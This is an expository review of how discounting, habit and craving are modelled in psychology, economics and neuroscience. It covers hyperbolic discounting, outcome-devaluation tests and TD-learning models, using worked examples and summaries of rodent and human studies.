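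The curve changes if the risk is unknown. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.2 per day. The average chance of survival falls by about 10% over the first day, but by only about 1% between day 30 and day 31. Nearly all the high-risk rewards have disappeared by then, so any that remain are almost certainly low-risk.

Sozou showed that one particular spread of possible risks gives Mazur's formula exactly. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the argument. Let each possible λ have the weight (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so that low risks are more likely than high ones and the average risk is k. The chance of survival, averaged over all the possible risks from zero to infinity, is then

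∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(D + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(D + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kD)

If k is 0.1 per day, a reward has a 25% chance of surviving 30 days. So even a person who didn't mind waiting would value 100 in 30 days at 25.

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) tested this in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*. They gave 31 students in Tokyo hypothetical choices between smaller immediate sums and 1,000 yen after delays of up to 25 years, then asked them to estimate their chances of receiving the delayed money. The estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, as Sozou's theory predicts. Students whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply, but the correlation of 0.47 leaves much of the variation in discounting unexplained. The students also gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices.

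Unknown risk also does not easily explain why people change their minds. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how a rational person's estimate of the risk falls as time passes and the reward is still available. If k starts at 0.1, it should fall to 1/70, or about 0.014, after 60 days without mishap. The 100, now 30 days away, is then worth 70, which is still more than 50, so the person sticks to the plan. The theory predicts a reversal only if people fail to learn from the fact that the reward is still available, perhaps because they treat each day as a fresh start.

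### A vote among learners

Kurth-Nelson and Redish arrived at the same hyperbolic curve from TD learning. TD learning with a single discount factor γ can only discount exponentially, because a hyperbolic discount rate depends on how far away the reward is, and a single stored value doesn't record that distance.

Their solution was a simulated agent made up of many small TD learners, each with its own γ, that vote on what to do. Each learner discounts exponentially, but if γ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^D across learners is 1/(1 + D), a hyperbola with k equal to 1 per step. This is Sozou's calculation again, since γ = e^(−λ) turns an even spread of γ into his spread of λ. In Mazur's lever test, the agent behaved as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

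This agent reverses its choices, unlike a rational person facing an unknown risk. Suppose it averages the values of just two learners, with γ at 0.99 and 0.8 per day. When the choice is between 50 now and 100 in 30 days, the patient learner values the 100 at 74 and the impatient one values it at almost nothing. The average is 37, so the agent chooses the 50. With 60 days added to both delays, the impatient learner gives almost no value to either reward, so the choice depends on the patient one. The averages are about 14 for the 50 and 20 for the 100, so the agent prefers the 100. As the rewards come closer, the impatient learner's value for the 50 rises enough to switch the agent's choice to the 50.

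Dopamine cells in mice have different discount factors, which fits this idea, and engineers have built artificial agents on the same principle. But finding several discount factors in the brain doesn't show that they influence choices equally. If the most patient ones determined every choice about money, those choices wouldn't show hyperbolic discounting.

### Poor foresight and difficult sums

People may also appear to discount the future because they can't picture it clearly. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model a person who cares equally about every date but has only a noisy impression of how good or bad a future event will be. The sensible response to a noisy impression is to move it towards the average for events of that kind. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the time t until the event, then on average

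estimate = average + (true value − average) / (1 + αt)

Here α is the daily increase in the noise's variance, divided by the variance in value among such events. If the average value of such events is zero and α is 0.1, the person's estimate of a reward of 100 in 30 days averages 25. The person therefore takes 50 now instead and looks impatient.

One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole ahead. The driver would lose 2 units of utility by swerving and 4 by hitting the hole. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and from a distance the noise in the driver's view has nine times the variance of pothole damage. The driver's average estimate is therefore a loss of 1.3, which is less than the loss from swerving, so the driver carries on and hits the hole. The driver cared about the damage all along, and a clearer view would have prevented it.

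Unlike ordinary discounting, the model also predicts that a good event will look better from further away if it is worse than average for its kind. For example, a mediocre holiday might seem more attractive a year ahead than the week before.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that discounting depends on how accurately an agent foresees the future. Monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the same delays were part of a foraging task. People also made more patient choices about work when they had an hour to think before deciding. If discounting comes from poor forecasts, it should vary with what people are forecasting. Consistent with this, Story and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.25 between people's discount rates for money, health and holidays.

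But valuing a stated sum of money doesn't obviously require foresight. Enke, Graeber and Oprea suggest in *Complexity and Time* (2024) that the arithmetic is difficult. They asked people to value payments such as 50 dollars reduced by 4% twelve times, which comes to about 31 dollars. They paid any winnings immediately, so time preference could not affect the answers, and any departure from exponential discounting was a mistake that cost participants money.

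People still valued payments too low after a few reductions and too high after many, which is the hyperbolic pattern. In ordinary choices about delayed money, measured annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. When reductions replaced the delays, it fell by 4.8 points, 86% as much. Fitting Laibson's formula to these answers gave a β of 0.85, which researchers would normally read as a preference for immediate rewards.

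The same seems to happen when the delays are real. Across 500 participants, answers to matching problems with and without delays correlated at 0.34. In a separate group, impatience declined only a tenth as much when people felt sure of their answer and gave the same one if asked again. Writing the dates or sums as algebra problems, with a time limit, made the decline stronger.

This is strong evidence that much of the curvature in choices about money comes from error, but error doesn't explain everything. When Enke and colleagues pushed both payments back by four or six months, measured annual impatience fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The drop was unrelated to how unsure people felt, and it did not occur in the version without delays, so people do seem to have a small preference for immediate money. Enke and colleagues recommend measuring this preference by delaying both options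 by the same amount, because the shape of the curve reflects both the preference and mistakes.

### Two systems in the brain, or one?

In 2004 Samuel McClure, Laibson and colleagues looked for the cause by scanning people's brains as they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. Reward-related regions, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the options was immediate. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delays. They proposed that one brain system gives extra weight to immediate rewards, which would account for β, while another evaluates all rewards and discounts delayed ones less steeply.

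Kable and Glimcher challenged this in 2007. They offered people a fixed immediate sum or a larger delayed one and inferred from each person's choices how much they valued the delayed sum. Activity in the ventral striatum and parts of the cortex tracked that value at both short and long delays. The regions that McClure's team had linked to immediate rewards may have been responding to rewards that people valued more. Takahashi and colleagues raise a similar problem. Immediate rewards are also more certain, and certainty affects activity in the same regions.

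Kable and Glimcher's result is hard to reconcile with a system that responds only to immediate rewards. But a single value signal could still combine several inputs, such as the outputs of multiple learners or an estimate of risk, so the result doesn't explain the shape of the discount curve.

Story and colleagues propose a different pair of systems, model-based planning and model-free stored values, which can produce reversals even if both discount exponentially at the same rate. For example, a dieter planning the week might value eating biscuits and losing weight equally, at 10 each. Seeing the biscuit tin then triggers the stored value of eating biscuits, which is also 10. Abstaining has no stored value because the dieter has never experienced its benefits. If the two systems have equal weight, eating is now worth 10 and abstaining 5. The dieter gives in because of the sight of the tin,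 and would do so less often if it were hidden.

A change in bodily state can have the same effect. In a study of childbirth that Story and colleagues describe, women asked about a month before labour tended to prefer avoiding spinal anaesthesia, but many changed their minds once labour began. Pain relief had become more valuable to them than they had expected, which is enough to explain the change without a discount curve.

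### Naive and sophisticated planners

Economists call people who reverse their choices naive if they expected to follow their plan, and sophisticated if they correctly predicted that they wouldn't. For the choice in the table, a bank could offer a binding contract on day 0 that pays 80 on day 90 and removes the option of taking 50 on day 60.

A sophisticated person knows that without the contract they will take the 50, which is worth 7.1 to them today. The locked-in 80 is worth 8, so they sign. A naive person expects to wait for the full 100, worth 10 today, so they turn the contract down, but on day 60 they take the 50.

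Such a contract is a commitment device, an arrangement people use to restrict their own later choices. Apps that block distracting websites are another example. Mortgages also force people to save, although that isn't usually why people take them out. According to Gabaix and Laibson, products people buy purely to restrict themselves are rare, and most experiments find that people have only a weak demand for commitment and will pay little or nothing for it.

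Several things could explain why people show little demand for ways of restricting their future choices. They may be naive about changing their minds, or they may do it too rarely for it to matter. They may also change their minds because they have learned something. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, people never want to restrict themselves because they will see the options more clearly later.

The discount curve can't show which of these explanations is right. Someone who values 100 in 30 days at 25 may dislike waiting, think there is a 25% chance of getting it, have only a vague idea of what it will be worth, or miscalculate. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to change something other than the delay, for example by guaranteeing the payment, describing the outcome more vividly or doing the arithmetic for the participant. The cause also determines whether commitment would help.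 A binding contract gets the sophisticated saver 80 instead of 50, but a binding birth plan would have denied many of the women in the childbirth study the pain relief they had come to want.

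## How do experiments tell habits from goal-directed actions?

In Story and colleagues' model, the dieter eats a biscuit because the sight of the tin triggers a stored value. A dieter who wanted a biscuit more than weight loss would do the same. One way to distinguish them is to make biscuits worthless to both dieters and see who still reaches for the tin. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed this test with rats in the early 1980s, and most research on habits still relies on it.

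### Making the food worthless

In outcome devaluation, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then take the rat away from the lever and make the pellets less appealing to it. They may let it eat its fill of pellets in its home cage, or let it eat some and then make it sick with lithium chloride. Finally, they return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, and count how often it presses.

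De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that, to pass, the rat must know that pressing brings pellets and take account of how much it wants them now. If it does both, pressing is a goal-directed action and the rat slows down. If pressing is a habit, the rat carries on, because the lever and chamber that trigger the action haven't changed.

The researchers withhold the pellets so that the rat can't learn from eating them during the test. If pellets came, a rat acting out of habit would press, taste one that now disgusts it, and soon press less, just as if it had worked out the consequences beforehand. Without pellets, their lost value can reduce the rat's pressing only if the rat combines two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Any rat eventually presses less when no food comes, so researchers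 compare its pressing with pressing for a food that has kept its value.

After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food. After extensive training, they keep pressing for it.

Another test, contingency degradation, changes the action's effect rather than the food's value. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding now prevents a reward that would otherwise have arrived. The animal can learn this only by experiencing the new arrangement, so a habit shows up as slow adaptation.

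### Habits and goals depend on different brain regions

Researchers have also run devaluation tests on animals with damage to specific brain regions. In studies reviewed by Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) in *Navigation through the complex world*, animals' actions stayed sensitive to devaluation when the dorsolateral striatum was disrupted. This is the region where Mohebi and colleagues found the shortest time horizons. Damage to the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum has the opposite effect, and rats keep working for spoiled food even after moderate training. *Long-term memory, synaptic plasticity and dopamine in rodent medial prefrontal cortex* reports a similar bias towards habit after damage to the prelimbic area, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex.

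A rat without a working dorsolateral striatum can behave more flexibly than a healthy rat with the same training. This suggests that the healthy rat still has the means to act for a goal, but that another process now controls its behaviour. If brain damage only ever made rats less flexible, the explanation might simply be that flexible behaviour is more demanding and so easier to disrupt.

The evidence from people is weaker but supports the same conclusion. De Wit and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study of a game in which participants had to stop responding for outcomes that had lost their value. People with stronger connections between the caudate and the prefrontal cortex did better, while those with stronger connections between the rear putamen and the premotor cortex did worse. The caudate and putamen correspond roughly to the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum in rats.

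### Stored values against plans

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained these results using reinforcement learning. They treated habits as model-free control and goal-directed action as model-based control.

Suppose pressing the lever has always brought a pellet worth 10. A model-free learner has stored 10 as the value of pressing. This value stays the same when the pellets later make the rat sick, because the rat isn't pressing the lever at the time. The rat therefore presses again when it returns to the chamber. A model-based learner works out that pressing would now bring a worthless pellet, so it doesn't press.

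Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that more training favours the stored value because the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain, the stored value or the one from planning. Stored values are unreliable at first because TD learning passes value back from the reward only one step at a time. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but simulating what will happen introduces its own errors. Suppose planning has an uncertainty of 3 throughout training, while the stored value's uncertainty falls from 8 to 1. Planning controls the action until the stored value's uncertainty drops below 3, then habit takes over. Carvalho and colleagues note that this also explains why rats stay goal-directed for longer in complex tasks, where stored values take longer to settle.

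Daw and other colleagues later designed the two-step task, a game meant to separate the two kinds of control in people without making them sick. The player first chooses between two pictures. One leads to room A 70% of the time and room B 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. In each room, the player chooses between two more pictures, either of which may pay money. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains that the chances of payment drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so players have to keep learning.

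Unusual transitions help distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose a player chooses the picture that usually leads to A, but ends up in B and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose that picture again because money followed it, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to switch, because B now looks better and the other picture is more likely to lead there.

| Result of the first choice | Model-free tendency next time | Model-based tendency next time |
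|---|---|---|
| Usual room, money | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual room, no money | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual room, money | Repeat | Switch |
| Unusual room, no money | Switch | Repeat |

Researchers look at how often each player repeats the first choice in each of these four situations. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* describes a version with 201 trials. Researchers can then fit a mixture of the two strategies, since one person's choices may show signs of both.

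A low model-based score doesn't necessarily mean that someone plans badly. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* used simulations to show that planning didn't improve performance in the original game, so a player could skip the effort without doing worse. The model-free pattern is also an odd measure of habit, because a player who switches pictures after one unpaid trial is responding quickly to reward, whereas the overtrained rat keeps pressing for food that makes it sick.

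### Passing the test without a plan

Nor does passing a devaluation test prove that an animal plans. It could instead use a successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow from the present one. In Carvalho and colleagues' notation, M(s, s̃) is the number of future visits to state s̃ that the learner expects when starting from s, with later visits discounted by γ. To get the value of s, the learner multiplies each predicted visit by the reward in that state, R(s̃), and adds up the results:

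V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) × R(s̃)

A rat with such a representation stores the fact that pressing leads to pellets separately from the value of the pellets. When the pellets make it sick, it lowers the value it has stored for them, and the value of pressing falls immediately, without the rat needing to simulate anything.

Carvalho and colleagues describe a way that Ida Momennejad and colleagues found to tell this apart from planning. Participants learned two routes. One went through states 1, 3 and 5 and paid 10 dollars, and the other went through states 2, 4 and 6 and paid 1 dollar. If γ is 0.9, starting at state 1 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and starting at state 2 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

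The participants then relearned only the second half of each route, starting from states 3 and 4. In one condition, the payments had swapped, so state 5 paid 1 dollar and state 6 paid 10. In another, the payments were unchanged but the paths had swapped, so state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. In both conditions, state 2 had become the better place to start.

A planner would choose state 2 in both conditions, and a purely model-free learner would still choose state 1, because it had learned nothing new about either starting point. A learner with a successor representation would choose correctly after the swap in payments but wrongly after the swap in paths, because it would still predict that state 1 leads to state 5.

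People adapted to both changes but did significantly better when the rewards had changed, as if they were combining planning with a successor representation. Alternatively, they might have planned throughout and learned new rewards faster than new paths. To test this, Momennejad and colleagues placed a new reward in a state that participants had learned to avoid. Only a reward had changed, so people who planned throughout should still have done well, but a successor representation would barely include a state that the person never expected to visit. Participants did about as badly as when the paths had changed, which supports the mixture.

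Ordinary devaluation changes only the food's value, so it can't distinguish a successor representation from planning. The difference matters for time preference because a successor representation's stored predictions already include the discount factor γ. An animal using one could respond at once to a change in the food's value while still relying on the discount it applied when it learned the route.

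### Habits from repetition alone

On the model-free account, rewards create habits. A simpler possibility is that people and animals tend to repeat whatever they have done before. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces both ideas to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. He proposed that actions become more likely when they are rewarded (the law of effect) and also through repetition alone (the law of exercise).

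Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned the law of exercise into a model of habit with no values in it. In a simple version, each action has a habit strength H between 0 and 1 in each situation, and every choice changes it:

H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it didn't, and α sets the speed of learning. The part in brackets is the action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly it was predicted to do it. If a mouse goes left when H for going left is 0.6, the error is 0.4. With α at 0.1, H rises to 0.64 whether or not the mouse finds water.

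In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a dopamine signal that behaves like this error. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and had to go to one side if the tones were mostly low and to the other if mostly high. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward, as a reward prediction error would. In the tail of the striatum, at its rear, dopamine hardly responded to reward but rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site.

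The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum shrank as mice learned to predict which way they would go after each sound, and changes in how they moved did not explain the decline. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same movement after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal for the same movement grew again. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal.

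The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a side, and over the session the mice came to favour that side. The stimulation didn't affect the choice on the trial when it was given, and it had no effect when it came with the outcome instead of the choice. Mice also showed no preference for a place where they received it, so they probably didn't find it rewarding.

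A system that only repeats past actions can't learn which ones are worth repeating. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner that used only action prediction errors kept choosing at random. When they added a system that learned from reward, the combined learner did better than the reward system alone. Similarly, silencing the tail of the striatum in mice had no significant effect early in training, but began to disrupt their choices consistently once they were right more than 65% of the time. It seems that reward first selects an action and repetition then preserves it. A habit could therefore reflect what was worth doing when the animal practised it.

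The evidence does not yet fully connect this signal to everyday habits. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw these responses in their own mice. Different groups of cells may carry the two signals. The experiments also show that the signal strengthens associations between sounds and actions, but do not show that habits require it. The team was still testing whether they do when the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre announced the result in *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025).

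Behavioural evidence also supports a role for repetition. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. Choices made more often in training produced stronger habits at test, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures. Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, found that mice often repeated a choice when the alternative would have earned more. The mice were faster when they repeated a choice, so repetition may save time even when it earns less reward.

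### A sudden switch after long practice

Outcome devaluation shows behavior only at separate points in training, because researchers usually test one group of animals early and another late. A third approach is to track the shift from goal-directed action to habit as it happens. This is difficult with thirsty mice, because they work for water on nearly every trial, whether they are pursuing a goal or acting out of habit.

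Moore, Wang and colleagues avoided this in *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* (*Nature Communications*, March 2026) by giving mice constant access to slightly unpleasant, acidic water in their home cages. The mice were not very thirsty, but they preferred the plain water they could earn by responding to a particular sound. They learned as quickly as thirsty mice, but alternated between periods of responding to the sound and periods of ignoring it, apparently depending on whether they wanted the water.

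After thousands of trials, this variation abruptly stopped and the mice responded to the sound every time. Devaluing the water no longer affected their responses, their movements became more automatic, and their pupils reacted less to errors. Mice with damage to the dorsolateral striatum on both sides of the brain never made this change.

The mice could switch to habit from one trial to the next, but only after thousands of trials. The headline of the university's press release, *Habits form far faster than science previously thought, new research shows* (Johns Hopkins University), is therefore misleading if it suggests that habits need little practice. Sudden switches might look gradual in a group average, since different mice would switch at different times. Daw, Niv and Dayan's account could accommodate a sudden change, because two uncertainties can change slowly until one exceeds the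 other. According to Johns Hopkins University, some mice also returned to goal-directed behaviour after a long period of habit.

Animals with the same habit can also differ in how much they perform it. Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026) describes experiments by Nozomi Asaoka, Diane Pagano and Yasunori Hayashi, who trained mice to act for a goal and then gave them four days of training designed to produce a habit. As the habit formed, connections from the anterior cingulate cortex to the retrosplenial cortex weakened. Mice with strong responses in a second pathway, from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to the central striatum, kept performing the action as much as before, while the others performed it less.

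The researchers could promote habit formation or change how much the mice performed the habit by manipulating the pathways. So a frequent action is not necessarily more habitual than an occasional one, and researchers still need a test like devaluation to find out whether an action is habitual or goal-directed.

### Why habits are hard to produce in people

De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to give people a habit in the laboratory and failed each time, which is surprising given how many habits people seem to have outside it.

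In one experiment, 74 students wore electrodes on both wrists. A white rectangle on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which they could prevent by pressing a left-hand foot pedal within three quarters of a second. The right side worked the same way. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected one wrist, told the participants so, and ran nine more trials without shocks. Participants with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but longer training didn't make this more common.

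Ninety-nine trials is far fewer than the thousands that Moore and colleagues' mice needed. But de Wit and colleagues also twice repeated a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, the only published success at the time. People pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they were full. Those with three days of training kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, while those with one day cut back. Neither repeat found this difference, and two later groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, did not find it either.

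Pool's and Gera's groups found that most of their participants kept pressing after either amount of training, and suggested that one day was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many participants still wanted the snack. Participants didn't have to eat what they earned during the test, so even someone who was full could sensibly collect crisps for later.

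To rule this out, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money as the reward, and after training they made one of the two outcomes cost participants money instead of paying them. Among the 107 students they analysed, the amount of training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped responding for that outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's groups and found more apparent habits where the devaluation had worked less well. That is hard to reconcile with habits forming after one day, since a real habit shouldn't depend on still wanting the snack.

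Even when devaluation works, someone can fail the test because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak. Healthy adults with plenty of time may control themselves well enough to hide a habit completely, so Robert Hardwick and colleagues gave people less time. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes their experiment, in which participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

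When participants had to respond very quickly, those with more practice were more likely to press the old key. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that the habit was always present, but that slower, goal-directed control usually overrode it.

Several groups have since replicated the effect of time pressure, but it may not extend to devaluation. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days. One group then had to switch to new responses for some pictures. Their rate of old responses fell by 19 percentage points when they had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to prepare instead of 0.2 to 0.5. The other group had to stop responding to pictures whose outcomes had lost their value. They made no fewer wrong responses when they had more time, and if anything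 slightly more. A measure that corrected for their tendency to hold back when rushed showed a small improvement with more time, but much less than in the switching group.

Time pressure may therefore reveal an old response that competes with a new one better than it reveals an inability to stop. Forgetting also complicates the devaluation result. Participants correctly remembered which outcome went with each picture 93% of the time at the start of training, but only 79% by the final session. Those who remembered less tended to show more apparent habits. They may have known which outcome was now worthless but forgotten which picture led to it.

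### Impatience without discounting

Suppose a phone app pays 5 dollars each evening to anyone who taps a button, and one user taps it every evening for a year. The app then offers 10 dollars to users who wait until morning, but this user taps the button in the evening as usual. An economist who treated the tap as a deliberate choice would conclude that the user's discount factor γ is at most 0.5 per night.

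If the tap was a habit, a discount inferred from it doesn't describe how the person made the choice. The sight of the button at the usual hour triggered the tap, without the person comparing 5 dollars now with 10 in the morning. Raising the morning payment to 100 dollars would show the difference. Someone who discounts at 0.4 per night would value it at 40 dollars and wait, while someone acting out of habit might tap anyway. Moving the button to another screen might do more to stop the habit than raising the payment.

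On the model-free account, the stored value of tapping may include a discount from when the person learned it, but the person didn't use that discount to weigh the new offer. On the repetition account, tapping has no stored value to discount.

A habit can look like patience for the same reason. Someone who has put part of every paycheck into a savings account for twenty years may keep doing so for months after inflation has made the savings worthless.

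## What does craving add to habit and impatience?

Craving is a strong desire for a particular thing, often set off by a reminder of it. Suppose a man is trying to eat fewer crisps but has a packet in the cupboard. He doesn't think about it until his daughter opens another packet beside him, and then he badly wants some. Discounting doesn't explain the change, because the crisps in the cupboard were just as close a minute earlier. Habit doesn't explain it well either. People act out of habit regardless of what the outcome is now worth to them, whereas this man is thinking about crisps and may go to some trouble to get them.

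He may want crisps without liking them. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems and that either can occur without the other. They write "wanting" in quotation marks to mean incentive salience, the pull of a cue for a reward. This is narrower than wanting in the everyday sense, because someone can feel that pull while believing that the reward isn't worth having.

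### Wanting without liking

To measure how much a rat enjoys a taste, researchers squirt a solution into its mouth and film its face. After sugar, rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws. After something disgusting, they gape and shake their heads. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the taste, so researchers can measure its enjoyment separately from how hard it will work for the taste.

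Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food. But Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded from their own experiment and earlier ones that such rats still enjoy tastes and can still learn about them. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reports that drugs acting on the brain's opioid system changed rats' facial reactions, while drugs acting on dopamine changed how strongly a reward drew the rats back but not their facial reactions.

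The claim about learning is harder to accept now, because when Steinberg and colleagues triggered dopamine bursts in rats, the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Both findings could be right if dopamine drives some kinds of learning and other brain mechanisms drive the rest. Steinberg's result doesn't challenge the claim about enjoyment, and Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, still held that liking doesn't depend on dopamine.

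Some of the evidence in people comes from Parkinson's disease, which doctors treat with drugs that imitate dopamine. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of more than 3,000 patients in which these drugs raised the odds of compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or eating by 2 to 3.5 times. That fits the idea that dopamine increases pursuit, although the figure doesn't show whether the patients also enjoyed these things more.

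### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether wanting simply reflects past enjoyment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, a study of 12 rats. If it does, no animal should want something it has always found disgusting. When one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat got a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever signalled sugar, and a third signalled nothing. The rats didn't need to press any of them. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

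The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They also pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

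The rats were no more attracted than before to the sugar lever or the lever that signalled nothing, so they weren't just more excitable. When they tasted the salt again later that day, their faces showed that they now liked it. A few days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

A TD learner that stores only one value for each cue can't do this. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −10, the salt is now worth +10, and each update moves the value by half the reward prediction error. The rat should avoid the lever when it first appears, because the stored value is still −10. Tasting the salt would then produce an error of 20 and raise the value to 0, and a second taste would raise it to 5. The rat should start to approach the lever only after tasting the salt, and only gradually.

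### How the body's needs could change a stored value

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) keeps the stored value but lets the body's current state adjust it when the cue appears. The adjustment, κ (kappa), equals 1 if the animal is in the same state as during training, rises above 1 if it needs the reward more, and falls below 1 if it needs the reward less. In most cases κ multiplies the value of the reward, so a food cue is more attractive when the animal is hungry and less attractive when it is full.

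For cases like salt, where the cue's learned value is negative, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ instead of multiplying by κ, because multiplying by a κ above 1 would only make the value more negative. If a cue has a learned value of −1.3 and κ rises from 1 to 5, the new value is −1.3 + log 5, or about 0.3, and the animal approaches.

The model describes the change but doesn't fully explain it. The modeller chooses whether to multiply or add, and sets κ by hand. The model also assumes that the brain can match cues to the needs they go with.

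Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a mechanism. Their learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water and salt, and trains each one with its own TD error. It then adds them up, weighting each by the animal's current need for it:

V = m_food × V_food + m_water × V_water + m_salt × V_salt

Suppose a rat has learned that a lever predicts 9 units of salt. If the weight on salt is −1 when the rat has plenty, the lever is worth −9. When the rat runs short of salt, the weight changes to +1 and the lever is immediately worth 9, without any change in what the rat has learned about it.

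There is some evidence for this in dopamine cells. In one experiment that Millidge and colleagues modelled, researchers fed rats one type of reward until they were full. On the first trial afterwards, before the rats had earned any more of that reward, its lever evoked less dopamine than the lever for another reward. The model also predicts that different dopamine cells should favour different types of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 cells from a monkey that received juice or banana, and found that 7 responded differently to the two. They call this support preliminary, and it comes from only one animal.

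The model's main weakness is that researchers have to assume which rewards get their own value. For the salt experiment, Millidge and colleagues assume that rats are born with a value for salt and keep updating it even when they have no use for it. That is plausible for something the body needs to survive, but less so for cigarettes or crisps.

A rat that planned, or one with a successor representation, could also revalue the lever at once if it knew that salt had become good. Robinson and Berridge doubt that the rats did this. In earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats failed to repeat actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it in their new state. It seems that a cue can become attractive before the animal can choose actions based on the same change. The two effects are hard to separate, however, because salt-deprived rats in another study did press a lever associated with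 salt more often, and a lever is both a cue and something to press.

Dopamine's part in the salt experiment is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine cells responded differently to salt when the animals needed it, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on the animals' appetite for salt.

### When craving looks like impatience

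In the multiplying version of Zhang and colleagues' model, κ applies to a reward that is available now but not to those that come later:

value = κ × (reward now) + γ × (value of what comes next)

They point out that this has the same form as Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Multiplying the immediate reward by κ has the same effect on choices as multiplying all later rewards by 1/κ, so 1/κ corresponds to Laibson's β.

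For example, suppose someone can have 5 biscuits now or 6 tomorrow, and γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. With κ at 1, the person waits for the 6. If hunger and the smell of baking raise κ to 1.4, the 5 biscuits are worth 7 and the person eats them now. The same person would pick the 6 if asked to choose a week ahead. An economist would see a preference reversal and might infer a β of about 0.7, although the person hardly discounts.

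A second experiment, on sugar, suggests that craving does favour whatever is close. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned that one cue came first, then a second cue, then sugar. The first cue was enough to predict the sugar, and the sugar itself gave the enjoyment. Some rats then received amphetamine, which raises dopamine, or had received repeated doses a month earlier. Both treatments mainly strengthened the response to the second cue in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. The drug had increased the pull of the cue nearest to the reward more than it had increased the prediction or the pleasure.

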